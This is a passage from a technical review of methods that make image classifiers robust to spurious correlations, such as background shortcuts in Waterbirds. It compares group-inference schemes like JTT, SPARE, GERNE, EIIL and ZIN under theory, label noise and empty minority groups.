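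If a class had only two clusters, of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, this rule would balance them exactly. It would add $n_2$ new images to the first and $n_1$ to the second, leaving $n_1 + n_2$ in each. In practice, SAGE produces more than two clusters, and they don't match the groups exactly. On Waterbirds, Luo and colleagues estimate that the minority groups' shares of the data rose from 3.8% and 1.2% to 21.6% and 12.5%.

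SAGE trains an ERM model on the real and synthetic images together. It then retrains the model's last layer on another synthetic set with the same number of images from each merged cluster, which replaces the group-balanced data that DFR requires. The table shows the worst-group accuracy from different parts of the procedure. The MetaShift experiment uses a version of the dataset with several indoor and outdoor settings in training and an unfamiliar one in testing.

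| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the original images | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| ERM with generic synthetic images added | 70.5 | 44.1 | 65.6 |
| ERM with SAGE's synthetic images added | 77.5 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| ERM on the original images, last layer retrained on synthetic images | 85.9 | 79.5 | 73.4 |
| Full SAGE | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

Images that Luo and colleagues generated by naming only the class in the prompt helped little or not at all, so the choice of what to generate matters. But on Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the gain comes from retraining the last layer rather than from enlarging the training set. Synthetic images worked better for this purpose than an equal number of balanced real training images, which gave 80.8%, 69.0% and 67.9%. This supports the argument about variety, although part of the advantage may come from what Stable Diffusion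 learned from its own, far larger training data.

Luo and colleagues also compared the synthetic images with group-balanced validation images. On Waterbirds the real images were better, at 89.7% against 85.9%. On CelebA the synthetic images were better, at 79.5% against 62.8%, but the real images were at a disadvantage because the comparison used a simplified form of DFR that draws only one balanced sample. The full form, which averages over several, has a published accuracy of 88.3%. The number of synthetic images also matters. On MetaShift, retraining the last layer with only two per cluster gave 62.6%, which is worse than the original ERM model.

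## The assumption that the spurious feature is learned first

JTT, SPARE and GERNE without group labels all use a first model's errors, confidence or outputs to find the minority. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Networks learn simple features before complex ones.
2. The spurious feature is simpler than the core feature.
3. A first model that stops early, or that strong regularization holds back, therefore relies on the spurious feature and errs mainly on the minority.
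4. Its errors therefore reveal the groups.

There is good evidence that networks learn simpler features first. Whether the spurious feature is the simpler one depends on the dataset, and even when it is, the first model's errors can fall on the wrong examples.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple features first and to neglect complex ones that predict the label just as well. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) describes an extreme case. Each training image pairs a handwritten digit with a photograph, a 0 always with a car and a 1 always with a truck, so either half predicts the class. Randomizing the photographs in the test set doesn't change a trained network's accuracy, but randomizing the digits reduces it to chance.

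The two halves always indicate the same class in training, so the network can ignore the photographs without penalty. Minority examples penalize such a shortcut, and two-stage schemes depend on how long it dominates despite them. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) tracked this on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, a common image network. They cut images of landbirds on land into bird and background and recorded the network's output for each part during training. The output for the background reached its final level much sooner than the output for the bird.

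A further assumption is that the simple features are the spurious ones. Li and colleagues trace it to biases observed in practice, such as reliance on colour. Tiwari and Shenoy warn that in some datasets a simple feature may be the best and least biased predictor.

### Early learning speeds

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues based SPARE on a theorem about the first training steps of a two-layer network. Each input is the sum of a core feature $v_c$, a spurious feature $v_s$ and noise. At first the network behaves almost like a linear model, and after $t$ steps the two features contribute about

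$$\kappa t\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa t\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

to the output in favour of class $c$. Here $\kappa$ is the same constant in both expressions, $n_c$ is the size of the class, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ count the examples with the spurious feature in this class and in the other one. The spurious contribution therefore grows in proportion to the strength of the correlation.

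On Waterbirds, the count is 3,498 − 56 = 3,442 for a land background and 1,057 − 184 = 873 for a water background, compared with 3,682 for the landbirds' core feature and 1,113 for the waterbirds'. If both kinds of bird are equally strong features, the formulas predict that the network will at first misclassify waterbirds on land if the background's squared strength is more than about 0.3 times the bird's, and landbirds on water if it is more than 4.2 times the bird's. Early errors on the raw data would then mostly reveal waterbirds on land, only one of the two minority groups, which is a good reason to balance the classes for the first model, as GERNE does.

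With two balanced classes and a majority share $\alpha$ in each, the theorem leads to the same condition that Fazla and Hashemi derived in June 2026 for very wide networks. They write $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ for the strengths of the core and spurious features. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with GERNE's extrapolation factor.) The margin, meaning the output in favour of the true class, initially grows at the speeds

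$$\text{majority: } \tfrac12\big(\beta_c + (2\alpha-1)\beta_s\big), \qquad \text{minority: } \tfrac12\big(\beta_c - (2\alpha-1)\beta_s\big).$$

If $\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c$, the minority's speed is negative, so the model at first moves towards the wrong answer on minority examples while it improves on the majority. This requires $\beta_s > 1.11\,\beta_c$ when $\alpha = 0.95$, and $\beta_s > 5\,\beta_c$ when $\alpha = 0.6$. The same thresholds apply to NSF's nearest-centroid rule, with $B^2$ in place of $\beta_s/\beta_c$.

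Suppose the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature. At $\alpha = 0.95$ the speeds are 1.4 for the majority and −0.4 for the minority. At $\alpha = 0.6$ they are 0.7 and 0.3, so the minority now moves in the right direction, but more slowly than the majority. JTT would miss the minority in this case because it relies on misclassified examples. GERNE's ranking and SPARE's clustering need only a gap between the groups that is large compared with the differences within them.

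Both results concern the start of training. Fazla and Hashemi prove that the losses diverge for an initial period, which could be very short, and they assume that separate parts of the network process the two features. They also report that, in a linear model with scaled synthetic features, the minority's peak loss changes at the predicted boundary. That check is less exact than it seems, because under their theory the squares of the scales act as the strengths in such a model. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the boundary should therefore lie at a scale ratio of about 2.2 instead of 5.

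A second theorem of Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues covers a slightly later stage, when the linear approximation has converged. The core feature then contributes at most about $\sqrt2\,R_s/R_c$ to the output on majority examples, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the noise-to-strength ratios of the spurious and core features. If the spurious feature's ratio is ten times smaller, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to an output whose target is 1. If the ratios are equal, the bound is about 1.41, which is above the target and therefore uninformative.

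### Separate scores for the two features

Fazla and Hashemi conclude that a single loss does not distinguish images that lack the usual background from images whose bird is hard to recognise. Their method, TCSL-CS, trains a separate network for each property. After every pass through the data, the first network gives each example the weight $\exp(-\ell_i/\text{median loss})$, where $\ell_i$ is the example's loss, so the easiest examples dominate the next pass. The second network then trains with the logarithm of the first one's probabilities added to its own outputs. It has little left to learn from an example if the first network already gives the true class a probability of 0.99. If that probability is 0.01, the second network has to make up a deficit of about 4.6 in the true class's output, which requires it to find another feature.

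Each example has two scores, which are its average losses under the two networks over all of training. The method clusters the examples by their losses under the first network and takes the high-loss cluster as the likely minority. It fills the rest of the training subset with low-loss examples, spread over the range of the second score if the subset is small. The method then trains a classifier on this subset in the ordinary way. The table compares worst-group accuracies for subsets of one tenth of the training data. EL2N measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the correct label.

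| Training data | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random tenth | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Tenth with the highest EL2N | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Tenth chosen by TCSL-CS | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |
| Random group-balanced tenth | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |

Keeping only the tenth of examples with the largest errors works well on Waterbirds, but on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B it is much worse than choosing at random, so a large error evidently doesn't mean the same thing in every dataset. JTT or GERNE would probably do less damage with the same ranking, because they give the other examples less weight instead of discarding them.

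### When the network learns both features together

The most direct challenge to the four-step argument is *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024), which uses datasets built so that the complexity of each feature can be set. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a function of some positions and determines the label, while the spurious feature is a function of other positions and agrees with the label for a share $\alpha$ of the examples.

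They used two kinds of function. A parity of degree $d$ is the product of $d$ inputs, and knowing only some of them is of no help in predicting it. A staircase of degree $d$ is the sign of

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_d,$$

which a network can learn one term at a time. With parities of degree 4 (spurious) and 10 (core), the network first relied entirely on the spurious feature and learned the core feature much later. JTT and SPARE identified the minority well in data of this kind.

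When the features were staircase functions, the network learned parts of both at the same time. The first term of each function is a single input, so the first part of a complex core feature is about as easy to learn as the first part of a simple spurious one. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases more typical of real data, and this seems right for birds, whose colour and size are easier to learn than their full shape.

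In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that a two-layer network learns the spurious feature first, and exponentially fast. But their core feature has no easy part, because the label depends on whether two inputs are equal and neither input alone helps predict it. The proof therefore supports the spurious-first order for features like parities, but leaves open what happens with staircase features, which do have an easy part.

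### A spurious feature about as hard as the core one

Qiu and colleagues tested the identification step on two deliberately difficult datasets. Hard Staircase has 60,000 examples, a spurious staircase of degree 10, a core staircase of degree 14 and a 90% majority. In Hard Domino, each image combines a cat or dog, which determines the label, with a truck or car, which agrees with the label 95% of the time. They paused the first model after every epoch (one pass through the data) and inferred the minority with JTT, with SPARE, by the highest cross-entropy loss and by the highest disagreement score.

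They measured success by the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples in both the inferred and the true minority divided by the number in at least one of them. The best score at any epoch was below 0.5 on both datasets. If a method selects as many examples as the minority contains, a score below 0.5 means that fewer than two thirds of its selections are correct.

A low score does not by itself make a method useless. Kumar's blur test has a Jaccard score of only 169/533 = 0.32 on Waterbirds, yet it achieved most of the possible gain. On the two hard datasets, however, retraining did not help. After Qiu and colleagues upsampled the best inferred group, worst-group accuracy was 42% on Hard Staircase and 53% on Hard Domino, no improvement on the original model. They also report correlations with the core feature on balanced data, which correspond to these group-balanced accuracies:

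| Training | Hard Staircase | Hard Domino |
|---|---|---|
| Without a spurious correlation | 88% | 85% |
| Ordinary training | 78% | 69% |
| Four debiasing methods | 35% to 64% | 39% to 58% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 81% | 78% |

All four methods made the network worse, and the lowest results were below chance. A likely reason is that the first model had learned part of the core feature, so its errors included many examples on which this partial rule fails. Giving these examples a large weight trains the network to follow the opposite of that rule.

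The spurious feature lowered performance by 10 points on one dataset and 16 on the other, so a shortcut can need correcting even when it is too complex for these methods to find. Retraining the last layer on balanced data recovered some of the loss, which indicates that the network had learned useful core features and that the identification step had failed.

Two constructed datasets don't show how common such failures are. Qiu and colleagues report that the inferred groups also matched the true ones poorly on all the real datasets they tested, but JTT has still improved worst-group accuracy on some real benchmarks.

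If the spurious feature is weaker than the core one, no correlation satisfies Fazla and Hashemi's condition, since $2\alpha - 1$ is never above 1. The first model then learns mainly the core feature, and its errors are images from both groups in which that feature is hard to see. Upweighting these images has little effect on the balance between the groups. Less correction is needed in this case, because harder spurious features did less harm to the final accuracy in most of Qiu and colleagues' experiments.

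### A weak correlation

Fazla and Hashemi also have a version of their model in which every image has its own feature strengths, and it shows what a weak correlation does to a ranking by confidence. Suppose that both features have an average strength of 1, and that in a few majority images the core feature has only half its usual strength, perhaps because a branch hides part of the bird. The initial speeds of the margin are then:

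| Image | $\alpha = 0.95$ | $\alpha = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Typical majority image | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Majority image with a half-hidden bird | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Typical minority image | 0.05 | 0.40 |

With a 95% majority, the network learns the typical minority image much later than both kinds of majority image, but with a 60% majority, it learns the half-hidden birds last. They therefore enter the pseudo-minority before typical minority images do, and upweighting makes the network concentrate on half-hidden birds while doing little to change the mix of backgrounds.

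The failure does less harm than it would under a strong correlation. A model that used only the background would give the usual class a probability of 0.6, compared with 0.95 when the correlation is strong. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the spurious feature hardly delayed learning of the core feature until $\alpha$ reached about 0.8.

### Training the first model for too long

A first model stops misclassifying minority examples once it learns the core feature or memorizes them. How long this takes depends on the strength of the correlation. Qiu and colleagues show that once a network makes the best possible use of the spurious feature, the gradient towards the core feature is $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times as large as it would be without the correlation. This factor is 0.96 for $\alpha = 0.6$, 0.19 for $\alpha = 0.95$ and 0.04 for $\alpha = 0.99$.

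For a simplified model of a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate the time at which the core feature overtakes the spurious one:

$$\tau = \frac{\log\!\big(\sqrt{\gamma}/w_0\big)}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

where $w_0$ is the initial size of the core feature's weight and the unit of time is one divided by the learning rate. With $w_0 = 0.01$, $\tau$ is about 18 for a 5% minority and 59 for a 1% minority. Strong correlations therefore leave more time to catch the first model while it is still biased.

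In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly when the minority share was large enough. But it could not memorize examples, because it received new ones at every step. On a fixed dataset with few minority examples, the network may memorize those examples first. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues note that the complex functions a network learns late in training overfit small minority groups, so training error is low but test accuracy is poor.

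JTT's error set is then nearly empty. GERNE would still fill its pseudo-minority, but with the images the network had fitted least well, which may not come from the minority. Averaging the losses over all of training, as TCSL-CS does, makes the result depend less on the stopping point. Kumar's blur test avoids the problem because it is run after convergence, to find memorized images.

Even one extra epoch before the groups are chosen can change JTT's results. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues compare groups from the first epoch with groups from the second on UrbanCars, where the background and an object are both shortcuts. The table shows how many percentage points the final model's accuracy changes from its accuracy on the training mix of images when one or both shortcuts point to the wrong class.

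| Method | Background | Object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, after 1 epoch | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, after 2 epochs | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| SPARE, after 2 epochs | −5.3 | −3.1 | −8.9 |

When JTT's first stage lasted one epoch, its correction left the final model more dependent on the object, but when it lasted two, the model depended more on the background. EIIL, which also infers groups from a first model, showed the same reversal. When there are several shortcuts, the length of the first stage can determine which one the second stage corrects and which one it strengthens.

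The right time also depends on whether the network is pretrained. SPARE's clusters appeared within two epochs in pretrained networks, but Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues used epoch 8 for a network trained from random weights on a subset of ImageNet. Although JTT found 82.6% of the minority examples in that dataset, it lowered accuracy on minority insects from 91.7% to 75.0%, while raising accuracy on minority frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%.

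A low learning rate delays memorization and may also strengthen the bias. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Barsbey, 2025) reports that large learning rates make networks more robust to spurious correlations. This is consistent with GERNE's use of a small learning rate for its biased model.

### Pretrained models that hardly use the shortcut

Most experiments on photographs start from a pretrained network, which has already learned general visual features from a large collection such as ImageNet. Qiu and colleagues compared pretrained ResNet-50 networks with randomly initialized ones on Waterbirds and on images built like those in Hard Domino. The pretrained networks relied little on the spurious feature throughout training, even when it was simple or the correlation was very strong. On Waterbirds, the randomly initialized network never learned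 the core feature.

If the first model hardly uses the background, the background causes few errors. Suppose the model correctly classifies 98% of the majority images in Waterbirds and 90% of the minority images. It then misclassifies 91 majority and 24 minority images, so JTT's error set has a precision of 21% and a recall of 10% for minority images. If each error counts 50 times, the minority's share of the total weight rises from 5% to only 14%, while the 91 difficult majority images receive 44%.

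The better the first model is, the less useful its errors are for telling the groups apart. If the first model is instead strongly biased, and is right on 99% of the majority and 10% of the minority, the error set contains 46 majority and 216 minority images, and the same upweighting raises the minority's share to 61%.

However, pretraining does not always remove the bias. Sagawa and colleagues' network was also pretrained, yet its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 6.7% after one epoch. SPARE's success on Waterbirds also depends on a pretrained network's early outputs differing by background. Differences in learning rate, regularization and stopping time probably explain part of the disagreement with Qiu and colleagues.

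Broader pretraining doesn't stop a network from encoding backgrounds either. Fazla and Hashemi searched for pairs of Waterbirds images with similar CLIP features and show pairs that match mainly in their backgrounds, although the birds are quite different. These are selected examples, and they don't show what errors a classifier trained on CLIP's features would make. Such a classifier could still rely on the bird, and ranking images by its errors would then miss the background even though the features clearly encode it.

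## What class labels alone cannot reveal

A first model's errors point to minority examples only if the model learns the spurious feature first. The training set is not enough to confirm this, because a single dataset does not show which features will stay predictive when the data change. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that core features can never be identified from inputs and class labels alone.

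### Two processes that produce the same data

The setting is a dataset merged from several environments (sources or conditions, such as different hospitals), with no record of which environment each example came from. A core feature directly causes the label, so it predicts the label equally well in every environment. A spurious feature's relation to the label can vary between environments.

Suppose each image shows a digit with one of two shapes and one of two colours. In process A, the shape causes the label and matches it 75% of the time, and the colour depends on the label. In process B, the colour causes the label and matches it 85% of the time, and the shape depends on the label. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

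| | Shape agrees | Colour agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Process A, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Process A, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Process B, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Process B, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either process, environments merged equally | 75% | 85% |

The merged datasets match in every other respect. Under both processes, both features agree with the label in 63.75% of the examples, only the colour agrees in 21.25%, only the shape in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%. A learning algorithm that sees only images and labels must therefore treat the two cases alike, although it should classify by shape in one and by colour in the other.

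The general theorem says that every such data distribution has an alternative explanation with different core features. The proof uses the fact that one can factor a joint distribution in more than one order:

$$P(x_c)\,P(y \mid x_c)\,P(x_s \mid y, x_c) = P(x_s)\,P(y \mid x_s)\,P(x_c \mid y, x_s).$$

On the left, the core feature $x_c$ produces the label, which helps produce the spurious feature $x_s$. On the right, their roles are reversed.

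Trusting whichever feature better predicts the label is itself an added assumption. It would work on Waterbirds, where the bird predicts the label better than the background does, but in the example it picks colour, which is wrong under process A.

Lin and colleagues built both versions, the two-class Colored MNIST and one they call MCOLOR, from handwritten digits. In the test data, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so a classifier that used only shape would score 75% on Colored MNIST and 10% on MCOLOR, while one that used only colour would score 10% on Colored MNIST and 85% on MCOLOR.

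| Method | Environment labels | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

ERM and LfF relied mainly on colour in both cases, and EIIL relied on shape in both. Only invariant risk minimization (IRM), which was given the environment labels, did well in both. IRM looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment.

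### Information that settles the question

Environment labels help because they show which relation varies. Group labels help because they convey somebody's judgement that a particular attribute, such as a digit's colour, is the one the classifier should ignore. Recording the colour itself adds no information, since it is already visible in the image.

Full environment labels are not always necessary. The method that Lin and colleagues propose, also called ZIN, uses auxiliary information $z$ about each example, such as the time or place of recording. It learns a function $\rho(z)$ that divides the examples into environments, and penalizes the model by

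$$\sum_k \Big[ R_k(w, \Phi) - \min_{w_k} R_k(w_k, \Phi) \Big],$$

where $\Phi$ extracts the features, $w$ is the classifier shared by all environments and $R_k$ is the loss in environment $k$. The penalty is the amount by which the loss would fall if each environment had its own classifier. ZIN chooses the division that makes the penalty as large as possible and the model that keeps the total of loss and penalty small.

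Whether this works depends on two conditions. Write $H(y \mid x)$ for the uncertainty about the label that remains once $x$ is known.

- No division based on $z$ may make the core features more informative, so $H(y \mid x_c, \rho(z)) = H(y \mid x_c)$ for every $\rho$.
- For every spurious feature, some division must make it more informative, so $H(y \mid x_s) - H(y \mid x_s, \rho(z))$ is positive for some $\rho$.

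Under further technical assumptions, the conditions are necessary and sufficient for ZIN to find the core features. In process A, the environment label satisfies them. If shape is known, also knowing the environment leaves the uncertainty about the class at 0.811 bits. If colour is known, it lowers that uncertainty from 0.610 to 0.595 bits, a difference that a small dataset might not reveal.

ZIN's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of $z$. In a simulation where the spurious relation varied along one map coordinate but not the other, its worst test accuracy was 77.2% when $z$ was the first coordinate and 16.8% when it was the second. On a CelebA task in which gender was correlated with smiling, ZIN's worst accuracy was 47.6% with one auxiliary attribute, the same as ERM's, and 67.3% with seven. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. Choosing a suitable $z$ also requires some knowledge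 of how the data arose, because a direct cause or effect of the label violates the first condition.

### Why EIIL fails, and what GERNE assumes

EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) tries to work without auxiliary information. It trains an ordinary model, then gives each example an environment weight so that the relation between the model's predictions and the label varies as much as possible across environments. It then applies invariant learning to these environments.

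Weights this flexible can depend on the label, which violates the first condition. Under process A, for instance, one could put every example whose shape agrees with its label in one environment and all the others in a second. Shape would then always predict the label correctly in the first environment and incorrectly in the second, so the true core feature would look as unstable as possible. The same kind of split can make any feature that predicts the label imperfectly look just as unstable.

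In EIIL, the first model determines which feature the method rejects. If that model uses colour, EIIL splits the examples by whether their colour agrees with the label. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both parts, so it looks stable and EIIL keeps it. EIIL also keeps shape under process B, where shape is the wrong feature to use, which explains the 17.8%.

Another simulation by Lin and colleagues shows how the outcome depends on what the first model learns. The table gives the worst accuracy over four test environments. The first two columns show roughly how often each feature indicates the correct label in training.

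| Core feature | Spurious feature | ERM | EIIL | ZIN, given the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3 | 16.8 | 85.4 |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0 | 46.7 | 82.9 |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4 | 53.8 | 75.9 |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6 | 59.4 | 64.7 |

EIIL improves on ERM most when the spurious feature predicts the label much better than the core feature, and does serious harm when the core feature is the much better predictor. In the first row, the ERM model probably relied mostly on the core feature, so EIIL removed that feature instead of the spurious one.

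GERNE without group labels can make the same error, since its pseudo-groups also depend only on the images, the class labels and a first model. Suppose this model uses colour and $t = 0.15$. The pseudo-minority is then the images whose colour disagrees with their label. When both pseudo-groups get equal weight, colour matches the label only half the time, so the final classifier learns shape. If shape is core, the classifier's accuracy on the reversed test data could reach 75%. If colour is core, it would fall to about 10%, whereas ordinary training would have given about 85%.

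JTT, LfF and SPARE make the same kind of assumption, usually that the spurious feature is the simpler one. The theorem does not show that this assumption is unreasonable. Nobody labels bird species by the background, and on satellite images of land cover EIIL raised accuracy in an unfamiliar region from 58.3% to 64.8%. But the evidence for the assumption has to come from knowledge of the task or from other data, such as GIC's comparison data. A high score on one benchmark shows only that the assumption held on that benchmark.

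### Other causes of low confidence

Even if the first model does rely on the spurious feature, its low confidence on an image can have several causes. The image may belong to the minority group, have the wrong class label, or be hard to classify for another reason, such as blur. A minority image needs more weight, a mislabelled one needs correcting or removing, and a blurred one needs no special treatment.

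The following figures are invented, for a problem with two classes. Entropy measures how undecided the model is, whatever the given label.

| Image | Probability of the given label | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Typical majority image | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Majority image with the wrong label | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Minority image | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Blurred image | 0.50 | 0.69 |

In this example, entropy distinguishes the mislabelled image from the minority image. But if the biased model used only the background, it would also give the minority image's label a probability of 0.01, and no function of its output could distinguish the two images.

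Label errors are common enough to matter. Oh et al. (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, cite an error rate of up to 40% in image datasets labelled by people. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks contain errors too. In the two-class Colored MNIST, 25% of the labels are wrong by design, and some Waterbirds images are mislabelled.

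### Label noise and error-based schemes

Oh and colleagues flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the training labels at random. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset and method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| Waterbirds, LfF | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 66.0 |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Waterbirds, END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
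| CelebA, ERM | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| CelebA, LfF | 78.8 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| CelebA, JTT | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| CelebA, END | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |

Label noise hardly affected ERM, but it made JTT on Waterbirds worse than ERM at 10% noise and far below chance at 20%. To see how this can happen, suppose that the first model uses only the background and that 10% of the labels are wrong. Its error set then contains about 216 correctly labelled minority images and 456 mislabelled majority images. Mislabelled minority images are not in it, because their wrong labels match their backgrounds. If each error counts 50 times, images with wrong labels carry about 60% of the total training weight. At 20% noise they carry 77%, and the second model learns to give the opposite of the right answer. Kumar's argument that extra majority images do little harm holds only if their labels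 are correct.

Less label noise can be enough to make a scheme fail. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) describes a test on coloured digits in which every class had a single colour and 1% of the labels were random. There was no real minority to find, and the test data had the same colours. JTT still reached 99.3% accuracy, but LfF's training collapsed after a few iterations and it reached 63.9%. LfF withstood much more noise on Waterbirds, so which scheme breaks first evidently depends on the dataset.

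Wrong labels can be cleaned first, but standard cleaning methods also treat high loss as a sign of error. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, tried several of these methods on a biased dataset with about 5,000 wrong labels. Most removed nearly all of the wrong labels, but also many of the minority examples. The methods kept more of the minority examples when Ahn and Yun gave them 50 times the usual weight, which requires knowing which examples they are.

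DENEB identifies minority examples first and deals with label noise afterwards. It trains a biased model on low-loss examples, samples images in proportion to the entropy of this model's output, and trains the final model with a noise-tolerant loss. On ten-class Colored MNIST with 1% minority examples and 10% label noise, DENEB reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training, 63.2% for JTT, 29.9% for LfF and 24.5% for EIIL. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 it reached only 26.1%, barely above ordinary training at 25.4%.

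END, the method in the table above, also selects examples by entropy. This works only if the first model is undecided about minority images, so Oh and colleagues penalize overconfidence and average the predictions of several versions of the network. On Waterbirds with 30% noise, up to 30% of the images that END selected belonged to the minority, compared with 5% of the training set. Most of the selected images were still not from the minority, and selecting by entropy also picks up blurred or ambiguous images, because a model is most undecided about those. Li and colleagues also argue that errors, losses and gradients can reflect label noise and difficulty as well as bias, so their method, CHORD, combines evidence from several representations instead.

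### Label noise and last-layer retraining

Methods that retrain only the last layer can fail in the same way. Stromberg and colleagues tested two that need no group labels for training. SELF retrains on the misclassified examples with the highest loss, and RAD gives more weight to examples that a heavily regularized last layer misclassifies. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
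|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| RAD after label correction | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
| Reweighting with true group labels | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 84.8 |

Reweighting with true groups lost less than 7 points at 30% label noise, so the damage comes mostly from how SELF and RAD choose examples. A more noise-resistant first model would not help, because its correct predictions for mislabeled images would differ from the labels, which would put those images in the error set.

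The remedy is to replace each label with the majority label among the image's nearest neighbours in feature space. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random and all 15 nearest neighbours belong to the same class, the vote is wrong only about 0.4% of the time. But if the features group images by background, a minority image such as a landbird on water may have mostly waterbirds as neighbours, and the vote would then replace its correct label with the wrong one. Stromberg and colleagues saw a related problem on Colored MNIST, where some clusters lay closer to the other class, so they had to use fewer neighbours. Their results also assume features from a network trained on correct labels, correctly labelled data for model selection and, for Waterbirds, retraining data with balanced backgrounds.

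Another approach is to use a small trusted dataset with group labels, which supplies the information that the first model's confidence lacks. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that uses such a dataset to weight examples. With up to 40% of the other labels flipped, the method's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and nearly all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero.

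### When the minority group is empty

All of these schemes need at least some minority examples. For GERNE, Asaad and colleagues explicitly assume that no group is empty. If every landbird is on land and every waterbird on water, there are no minority images to put in the less biased batch. It then has the same composition as the biased batch, so the expected difference between their gradients is zero, and extrapolation only adds noise. With two independent batches of equal size and $\beta = 1$, the update has the same mean as an ordinary gradient but five times the variance.

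Pseudo-groups do not solve the problem, and they make it harder to notice. GERNE can still put the least confident 5% of each class in a pseudo-minority, and the gradients of the two pseudo-groups will then differ. But both pseudo-groups contain only majority images, so the difference reflects how hard the images are instead of their backgrounds. In the notation of Proposition 1, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both zero, so no value of $\beta$ produces a minority share above zero.

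*Invariance Pair Guidance* (IPG; Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) supplies the missing information as pairs of images that differ only in the spurious attribute, such as the same bird on land and on water. For each image, IPG multiplies every feature by its last-layer weight for each class to measure how much the feature contributes to that class's score. A corrective loss penalizes differences between these contributions within a pair. A network could avoid this penalty by treating all images alike, so a second term keeps images of different classes apart.

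In each iteration, IPG takes one step along the gradient of the corrective loss and one along the gradient of the classification loss. If the share of pairs that receive two different predictions reaches a threshold, IPG rescales the classification gradient to a fixed fraction of the corrective gradient's length. Like GERNE, IPG steers training with an additional gradient, but the direction comes from a person's statement of what should not matter.

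Surner and colleagues tested IPG on Waterbirds-100, a version of the dataset with no minority images in training. With 124 pairs, worst-group accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 37.9% for ERM and 56.7% for GALS, which uses language to guide the network's attention. With only 40 pairs, IPG still reached 83.9%. They also reversed the task, making the background the class and the bird the spurious attribute. Bird and background always match in training, so the same images and labels fit either task, as in the swap between shape and colour, but here with real images. IPG reached 86.7% on the reversed task because the pairs showed which feature to ignore.

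These results do not show that the corrective gradient is the best way to use the pairs. Pasting a waterbird onto land creates a minority image, so after 124 such edits the minority groups are no longer empty, and resampling or GERNE could use them as well. Idrissi and colleagues found that subsampling did well on ordinary Waterbirds with only 56 images per group. The comparison on Waterbirds-100 does not include resampling or GERNE trained on the composite images. Surner and colleagues also chose IPG's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

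Good pairs are harder to make when the attribute is not a separable background. For CelebA, Surner and colleagues used an image generator to change a person's apparent gender while keeping the hair colour, but the edits also altered other features and left artefacts. Worst-group accuracy was 74.7%, well above ERM's 47.8% but below the 81.1% they quote for JTT. It varied by about 8 points between runs.

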